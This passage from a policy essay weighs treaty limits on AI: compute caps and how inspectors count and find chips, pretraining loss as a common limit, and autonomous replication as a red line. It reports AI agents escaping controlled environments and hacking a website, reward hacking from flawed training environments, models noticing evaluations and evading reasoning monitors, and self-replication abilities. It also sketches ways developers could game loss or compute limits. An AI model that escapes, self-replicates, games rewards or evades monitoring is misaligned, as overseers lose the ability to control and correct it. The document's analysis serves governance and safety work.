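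But the number has very different consequences in these documents. A developer that crosses the EU's line must assess and reduce the risks of its model and can then carry on. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under California's SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer that reaches the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, and one that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators can be fairly relaxed about where such a line falls, since crossing it mostly means paperwork. Companies and governments would fight much harder over the same number if crossing it were forbidden. A Chinese delegation also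 has little reason to see the number in a Californian statute as the natural limit.

A single cap would also affect states unequally. Developers with better algorithms get a more capable model from the same number of operations, so a cap would preserve their lead and prevent rivals from making up for it with more chips. A country with far more computing capacity than any other would lose much of the benefit of that capacity. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. In laboratory experiments, much smaller inequalities were enough to disrupt coordination.

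### Counting operations

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from becoming more capable. A limit on capability would fit that aim better than a limit on training compute, but a compute limit can be applied before training begins. Developers can calculate the number of operations in advance, whereas they find out what a model can do only by training it, which is too late if the model turns out to be dangerous. Training a leading model also takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

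For most language models, the calculation is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter: they multiply by it and add the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.67 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹² operations, or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

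An inspector can also estimate the total from the hardware. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of that speed, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Both methods leave room for dispute. DeepSeek-R1's underlying model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting all of them gives 6 × 10²⁵. The smaller figure is right, because the larger one includes operations the chips never perform. But if a treaty simply said "parameters", the parties could place the same model on either side of 10²⁵ FLOP.

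The hardware estimate depends on how heavily the chips were used. If 1,000 H100s ran for 40 days, they performed about 7 × 10²³ operations at 20 percent of peak speed and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at 50 percent. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the run had broken a cap of 10²⁴. The estimate also depends on numerical precision, since an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the ratio is higher on some newer chips. The argument over Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit depended on errors of about this size.

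### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute cap into monitoring known chips, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden ones. They expect the hidden chips to cause the most trouble.

The MIRI plan would gather known chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic would help show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer would give them copies of the model saved at two points in the run, along with the training data used between those points, and they would check whether training the earlier copy on that data produced the later one. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off, which is much easier to verify than what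 a working chip is calculating.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines they require, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Watching only the famous AI laboratories would not be enough, because Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

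Finding chips that factories sold before the agreement is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data cover 20.2 million leading AI chips and identify the companies that own 15.7 million of them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but that might still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips are unlikely to be in one place, and a cheat would need far fewer.

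The table below shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each possible cap at 40 percent of peak speed. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's view of whether outsiders would find a cluster if nobody took special care to hide it.

| Cluster, in H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Would outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years | No |
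| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years | Almost certainly not |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Yes |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One automated system for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government actively conceals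 them.

A low cap is more likely to stop training before it becomes dangerous, but a state could break it with a cluster that satellites will probably miss. With 1,000 hidden chips, it could exceed the MIRI cap in a month. Exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ in less than a year would take close to 100,000 chips, which are very hard to hide, but a cap that high permits far more powerful models.

The MIRI plan deals with this by limiting possession as well as training. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster that small would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone might still evade the limit by linking 63 such clusters over the internet, at a cost of about $31 million. If the connections caused no delay, the clusters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Training would be slower in practice, but developers are getting better at training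 over slow connections.

### What the cap would not count

Developers have several ways to make a model more capable without using more training compute. Better algorithms are probably the most important. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that they account for most AI progress, perhaps 60 or 80 percent.

Suppose that each year, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds. After a little over two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that used to take 10²⁵. After six years and four months, it would produce one that used to take 10²⁷. The strictest of the four plans would then permit models as capable as those the loosest plans, with caps a thousand times higher, permitted at the start. This would happen even if every developer complied and the cap stayed the same.

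Developers also keep training a model after the first and largest stage, often by having it attempt problems and rewarding its successes. A cap on the first stage alone would miss this later training. SB 53 therefore includes it in its total, and the MIRI plan sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much compute they use.

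The operations in this later training are harder to count. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens while attempting problems. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts use 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer then trains the model on the best tenth of the attempts, that training uses another 6 × 10²² FLOP. The developer would report a figure below the MIRI limit if it counted only the training, but 2.6 times the limit if it also counted the attempts.

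A company can also get more out of a model by using more computing when running it. Some models solve harder problems when they first write out long chains of reasoning, and a company can run many copies at once. If the same 1,000 H100s run the 100-billion-parameter model at an average of 10 percent of their peak speed, they produce about 500,000 tokens per second, enough for 10,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. A cap on training would not count any of this computing. The speed limits in Aguirre's plan and in Miotti and colleagues' plan might restrict it, but they would still allow clusters far larger than this one.

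Developers would also train right up to the limit. A run of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal under the MIRI plan and almost as dangerous as one of 10²⁴. Any numerical limit has this problem, and the drafters could allow for it by choosing a lower number. A more serious problem is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. This passes on some of the larger model's ability without repeating its training, so a run below the limit could benefit from one above it. Since the MIRI plan would keep existing models in use, any of them could be used as the larger model unless the rules forbade it.

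### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, he said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He also expected AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, so progress could speed up without much larger training runs.

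Developers normally keep training compute figures secret. But in 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below 10²⁶ FLOP and that future models would be much bigger, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog. The later models were far more capable, but most of those from 2026 still did not exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

McCandlish said that California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some of the most capable models, and that relying on it had already left one serious incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

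Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish thought this might affect his company more than most, because he believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors and so had more models between the two thresholds. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. On the same day, his colleague Kaplan discussed another possible measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

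People who follow proposals for an AI treaty reacted at once. backslashN's Shortform (2026), written under a pseudonym, said that McCandlish had confirmed that the figure included later stages of training, and called it "really bad news" for most agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than Plan A assumes, a state could hide a dangerous project more easily. Another commenter concluded that any pause would have to be shorter.

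In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones, such as Claude Fable 5, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guessed that techniques new in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using those techniques would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. On 10,000 hidden H100s, that would take nine and a half months. A model that needed 3 × 10²⁵ would take less than three months.

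Given this disclosure, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models with more than ten times the compute it used. Critics would probably say that this cap is too high to mean anything, as critics said of the 150-kiloton limit. A cap of 10²⁵ might have stopped many of these models, but McCandlish did not say how far below 10²⁶ they were. The MIRI cap would very likely have stopped the frontier models among them, though by a smaller margin than its drafters may have supposed. If such a model took just under 10²⁶ FLOP, it used less than a hundred times the compute the MIRI cap allows. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, they would close that gap in about four years.

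### Lowering the line

Supporters of a compute cap have long known that algorithms improve, and the obvious answer is to change the number from time to time. Scher and colleagues would let the parties do so after the agreement takes effect, and they want a small group to decide, starting with the United States and China. A small group could decide quickly, but either rival could presumably block a change. California has an easier task because its legislature can outvote a minority. SB 53 lets the state's technology department advise on which developers the law should cover.

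Negotiators could avoid repeated arguments by writing a timetable into the treaty. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ after about two years and to 10²² after about four to keep the permitted capability constant. But 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI plan lets anyone keep without monitoring, can perform 10²² operations in 18 days. By then the parties would have to control even smaller groups of chips, which they would have almost no hope of finding.

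A lower starting cap would delay dangerous models for longer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. With the same yearly improvement, a cap of 10²⁶ would prevent developers from building such a model for about two years, and a cap of 10²⁴ for more than six. According to the MIRI plan, learning how to build superintelligence safely might take decades, so six years would not be nearly enough.

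They therefore want to slow algorithmic progress as well. Their agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Enforcement would rely partly on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. If the prohibition reduced the yearly improvement in algorithms from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, a tenfold margin in the cap would last almost nine years instead of two. Koopmanschap and Barten note that nobody has yet worked out how much a research ban would achieve.

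A ban on research into better algorithms is much harder to police than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test many ideas on a small legal cluster, and a successful idea may fit in an email. It would also lead to the same disputes over definitions as a ban on superintelligence. The compute cap is fairly close to a bright line, but to last for decades it needs the support of a research ban, which is a far less clear rule.

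### Telling voters about 10²⁴

Few voters have any feeling for a number with 24 zeros. A minister could describe it as a month of computing on 1,000 chips, but this would make it sound small. Renting those chips at $2 to $3 per hour each would cost about $1.4 million to $2.1 million. People might reasonably ask why something a medium-sized company can afford should be illegal throughout the world.

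The minister would do better to talk about the models that people already use. Most people can understand "We will keep the AI we have, and nobody may build a bigger one," and it is the kind of qualitative rule that Schelling thought public opinion looks for. But none of the proposed numbers quite matches it. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the minister would have to explain why companies may keep the several models that took more than that to train in 2025, but may not train others like them. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would let companies build models much bigger than today's. To set a cap at exactly the present level, governments would need to know how much compute the largest existing model took to train, and its developer may not want to tell them.

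Even a well-chosen number would become harder to defend each time the parties lowered it. After the first reduction, the government would be forbidding training runs that had been legal the year before, and it would have to explain that mathematicians had found a more efficient method. A limit on unmonitored chips might be easier to explain, since people can picture a warehouse full of machines and see why an inspector should be allowed inside.

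## Pretraining loss as a common limit

A compute cap loosens as algorithms improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers instead compare their models by how well they predict unseen text, and base shared safety standards on that score.

The score is called pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stage, called reinforcement learning, researchers reward the model's successes.

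### Scoring a prediction

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of this figure over all N tokens in the test:

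loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a model predicts each word after "I" in "I really like chocolate", and gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.05. Without their minus signs, the natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average, 2.07, is the model's loss. A better model might give the same words 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, for a loss of 1.54. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 7.9 for the first model and 4.6 for the second. It is the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing between.

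### From 0.99 to 0.76

Pachocki thinks that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, pretraining loss alone can indicate much of a model's intelligence. To make his case, he published OpenAI's own scores, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the scores cover 13 models and come from a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase.

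The table gives the stages Pachocki described, as summarised in Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column applies Raschka's formula in reverse to show the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model at each stage gives to the right token.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token | Stage |
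|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but cannot name |

Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that does new mathematics, so a small measurement error could matter a lot.

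Pachocki cautioned that he does not know what the next abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. By then, he expects today's auditing methods to work less well and models to be better at noticing when they are being tested or trained. Letting a model reason in writing does not lower its loss, so the score leaves out whatever the model gains by reasoning. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

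Pachocki's proposal is fairly loose. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross the first one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be.

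They may not have long to decide, whereas the superpowers took 16 years to ratify their limit of 150 kilotons. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that and 0.68 after about four months. At the old pace, it would have taken almost a year and a half to reach 0.70.

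### Limits that evolve

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

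The education researcher Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That seems a little harsh, since one company cannot appoint an inspector for its rivals, and a figure OpenAI chose alone would have looked like an attempt to rig the race. But Downes is right that nobody could break the rule as it stands. In Fearon's account of bargaining, parties that doubt they could monitor a precise agreement tend to sign a vague one, and the same may be true of companies.

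OpenAI argues for a common rule on the grounds that a cautious developer otherwise falls behind. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its controlled environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. The complaint is plausible and applies equally to countries.

### Anthropic's curve, on another scale

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He also welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses in response. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he thought it was a better indicator of a model's ability than training compute. But he did not think a limit should be based on loss alone.

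*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures from his post. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. The loss then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. An internal model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.225, and Kaplan confirmed that it is the strongest Anthropic uses internally.

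These figures are not on OpenAI's scale. If they were, Claude 1 would have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 window in 2023, years before either company had a model that could do new mathematics. A loss depends on the test text, and OpenAI's test text is private code that Anthropic does not have. It also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

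Suppose that two models predict a passage of 450 characters equally well, and that for each of them the negative logarithms add up to 90. One model divides the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.90. The other divides it into 130 and scores 0.69, which would put it in Pachocki's window. Dividing by characters instead fixes this, giving both models 0.20. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim's objection that the adjustment was not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal anyway. The adjustment is indeed easy, but once the parties make it and replace OpenAI's code with a text that everybody can use, they will need new numbers in place of 0.76 and 0.70.

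### Three drawbacks

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show this, he set the losses against Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these pairs of figures:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | Capability score |
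|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability, a larger gap than the 16.4 points between Fable 5 and the internal model of November. A government ban on models with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The capability scores are not perfectly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This does not affect comparisons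 between OpenAI models.

Over longer periods, loss and capability do move together, as the table also shows, but the gain in capability that accompanies a given drop in loss keeps changing. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index.

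Kaplan's second objection is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. A developer that wants to stay within the limit has to make its loss look worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index has a greater downside for the developer, which must either sell a worse product or lie about its results.

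A made-up example shows how easily this can be done. Suppose a model gives three candidates for the next token probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and these prove accurate in the long run. Its average loss is 0.80. The developer then flattens the probabilities to 52, 28 and 20 percent. The model's first choice stays the same and is right just as often, but the loss rises to 0.87, which on OpenAI's scale is nearly back to GPT-4.5. An inspector with access to the model could reverse this trick by sharpening the probabilities again. Kaplan's examples are subtler. A developer could change how quickly the model's adjustments shrink near the end of training, or add a second objective to next-token prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also supports him, with a mathematical analysis showing that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity.

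His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models, and that this may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training teaches the model to pursue the reward instead of doing the task as intended. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

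Kaplan offered some data on this. Four Claude models went through the later stages of training at about the same time, and Anthropic audited each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan rightly called this preliminary, since there are only four models, all from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

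Kaplan acknowledged that letting pretraining loss keep falling also carries a risk. Models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less. He said that the models used as monitors will improve too, and judged that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted was more dangerous. Pachocki is more worried about losing sight of what models are thinking. Neither has enough evidence to settle the disagreement, and a rule that covered both stages would remove the need to choose between them.

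Kaplan would instead keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much of that work people still oversee. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with employee-like access, and could test models before release. Both companies have already committed to this. The measures would also fit Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model starts work on AI research.

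In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly thinks that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance. Using several measures is probably better than any single number for companies that want to manage their own risks, but it is harder for states. A government could dispute a breach on any of the four measures, and somebody must decide what happens when three look safe and one does not.

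### Could 0.76 become a focal point?

Limiting loss fixes the main fault of limiting compute. When a developer finds a better way to pretrain a model, the loss falls even if the compute stays the same, so governments would not have to lower the limit every year to keep up. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric for limits of this kind. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, thought it much better than compute alone. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said he prefers compute caps, because a limit on the models that developers train doesn't stop them accumulating better algorithms in the meantime. Davidmanheim replied that loss was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone could not be enough.

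Rivals may not settle on a particular loss, however. The best argument for 0.76 is that it marks the point at which one company's models began to do important mathematics, much as a known test gave American scientists a reason to choose magnitude 4.75. But a Chinese developer cannot calculate its own score on that scale, because the test is OpenAI's private code. A Chinese negotiator who proposed 0.76 would be accepting a line whose position only an American company could check. OpenAI's internal model has also already passed 0.76, so it is not a natural stopping place.

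The upper end of Pachocki's window looks more promising. It is rounder, no published OpenAI score has reached it, and it lies very close to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where perplexity is exactly 2. Mathematicians might be drawn to that point, like those in Schelling's remark who would head for the centre of gravity. But it has no special connection with danger, and it would move if someone divided the text into tokens differently.

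States could avoid the problem by using an existing model as the line. They might ban training any base model that predicts an agreed text better than the named model does. The rule would still work if the text or tokens changed, because inspectors could score the named model again. Any government could do this itself if the developer had published the model in full. But if the named model were weaker than others already in use, the rule would outlaw those stronger models, and if it were private, the parties would depend on its owner. The owner's government would also probably like the line better than its rivals would.

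Even if governments could measure pretraining loss perfectly, they would not know at what loss models become dangerous, just as the players in Magdeburg knew the exact count but not the threshold. When OpenAI released its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### An exam that developers want to fail

To check whether a model complies with a limit on pretraining loss, inspectors need a text to measure the loss on, a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and some assurance that it is the right copy. Each of these requirements creates difficulties that counting chips does not.

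The test text has to be secret. A developer that knew it consisted of computer code could stay under the cap by leaving most of the code out of pretraining, then train the model on code later. Developers usually have the opposite concern, that a model has seen the test in training and scores too well. The text also has to be new, or an honest developer might exceed the limit merely because its model had been trained on the same passage. And the parties must agree on its language. A model trained mainly on Chinese will probably do worse on English, so each side would prefer a test in the other's language. A mixture is the obvious compromise, but they would still have to agree on the proportions.

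Inspectors may not need to take the model away. The developer could run it on its own computers, under supervision, and give inspectors only the probabilities. This exposes much less than handing over the model, which matters if Coe and Vaynman are right that states refuse monitoring that reveals too much. It still reveals how far a country's developers have got. A developer could present an earlier, weaker copy, so inspectors would have to verify that the model they tested is the finished one, perhaps by repeating part of the training, as the MIRI plan would have them do to verify compute.

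One advantage of a limit on pretraining loss is that an honest developer can see it coming and stop, because the loss falls gradually during pretraining and developers can forecast it. Tests of what a finished model can do give much less warning.

A limit on pretraining loss does not help with an undeclared model, because outsiders cannot observe its loss. States that adopted one could use loss to check whether a declared run had exceeded the limit, but they would still have to track chips to be confident that there were no undeclared runs.

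### Explaining 0.70 to a parliament

A minister defending a limit on pretraining loss would have to explain that lower numbers are more dangerous. A score called "model IQ" would be much easier to explain, and people would understand a promise not to build machines above a certain IQ. But the minister would still have to explain why the law had stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, which could happen because the score covers only pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. Climate ministers had an easier task because everyone knows what a degree is and no company controlled the temperature measurements.

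## Autonomous replication

Training compute and pretraining loss are indirect measures of what a model can do. Governments could instead name one dangerous ability and forbid developers to train any model that has it. The best-known candidate is autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. A developer can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centre, but it has no single way to shut down copies running on machines it does not know about, and any copy that survives can make more.

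### From a test to a red line

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested the model for autonomous replication and found it ineffective. Later that year, METR tried four simple agents on 12 tasks that a replicating system might have to do. The agents completed only the easiest.

Chinese and Western scientists made autonomous replication a red line at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, when models still seemed far from capable of it. The meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* signed there, an AI must never "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao among the signatories, and all four later signed the call to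 prohibit superintelligence. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic.

Two months later, ministers at the AI summit in Seoul recognised the risk of "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", in a passage that *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* quotes.

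This history gives autonomous replication an advantage as a focal point, because a negotiator looking for an ability that scientists on both sides have already named would soon find it. Governments also seem to give up little by banning it, since none wants AI systems that nobody can switch off. Intelligence services may be an exception. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that hackers aligned with governments have reasons to use AI agents that spread by themselves.

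### What inspectors would have to interpret

The Beijing wording sounds simple, but an inspector would have to interpret nearly every term in it.

| Words in the statement | A case that inspectors would have to decide |
|---|---|
| "be able to" | A model makes a working copy in one attempt out of 20, and only with special tools |
| "copy" | An agent installs a compressed version of itself that performs a little worse |
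| "itself" | A model installs a different company's model, because it cannot reach its own files |
| "explicit human approval" | A person tells an agent once to spread, and it makes every later copy alone |
| "and assistance" | A company lets its agent start more copies on the company's own servers whenever demand rises |

The statement partly settles the third case because it also covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an agent that installs a much weaker model seems to stay within the rule. The fourth case is harder because a criminal who releases a self-copying agent has explicitly approved of the copying, and the drafters can hardly have meant to allow that.

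The fifth case depends on which text the parties adopt. The Seoul wording requires only human permission, while the Beijing wording, read literally, says an AI system must not be able to copy itself unless a person also helps. This would cause trouble for ordinary business, because AI companies run many copies of their models and use software that adds more when customers are waiting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test of this situation, in which agents must balance a changing workload and evaluators record whether they replicate. It defines self-replication more technically, as deploying a complete, working replica, including the model's weights (its internal numbers), its code and the software it runs on, "without human supervision". Inspectors could look for those components on a computer, but they might still disagree about whether someone who could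 have read the logs but didn't was supervising.

Drafters would also have to choose between banning the ability to self-replicate and banning the act. The Beijing statement bans the ability. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that a red line should forbid. A ban on the act draws a clearer line, since a copy is either running on somebody else's computer or it isn't, but the rule has already failed by the time anyone finds the copy. A ban on the ability could apply earlier, but the line would be less clear because abilities come in degrees.

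### Four steps and twenty tests

Evaluators usually divide replication into steps. The system has to get computing resources, by paying for them or breaking into someone else's machines. It then has to obtain a model's weights, start a working copy on the new machine, and keep that copy running when somebody tries to remove it.

RepliBench, which the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, has 20 evaluations covering simplified versions of these steps. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing resources, but struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep access to those machines.

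Some RepliBench results are less alarming than they sound. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups, but the score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of tries has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

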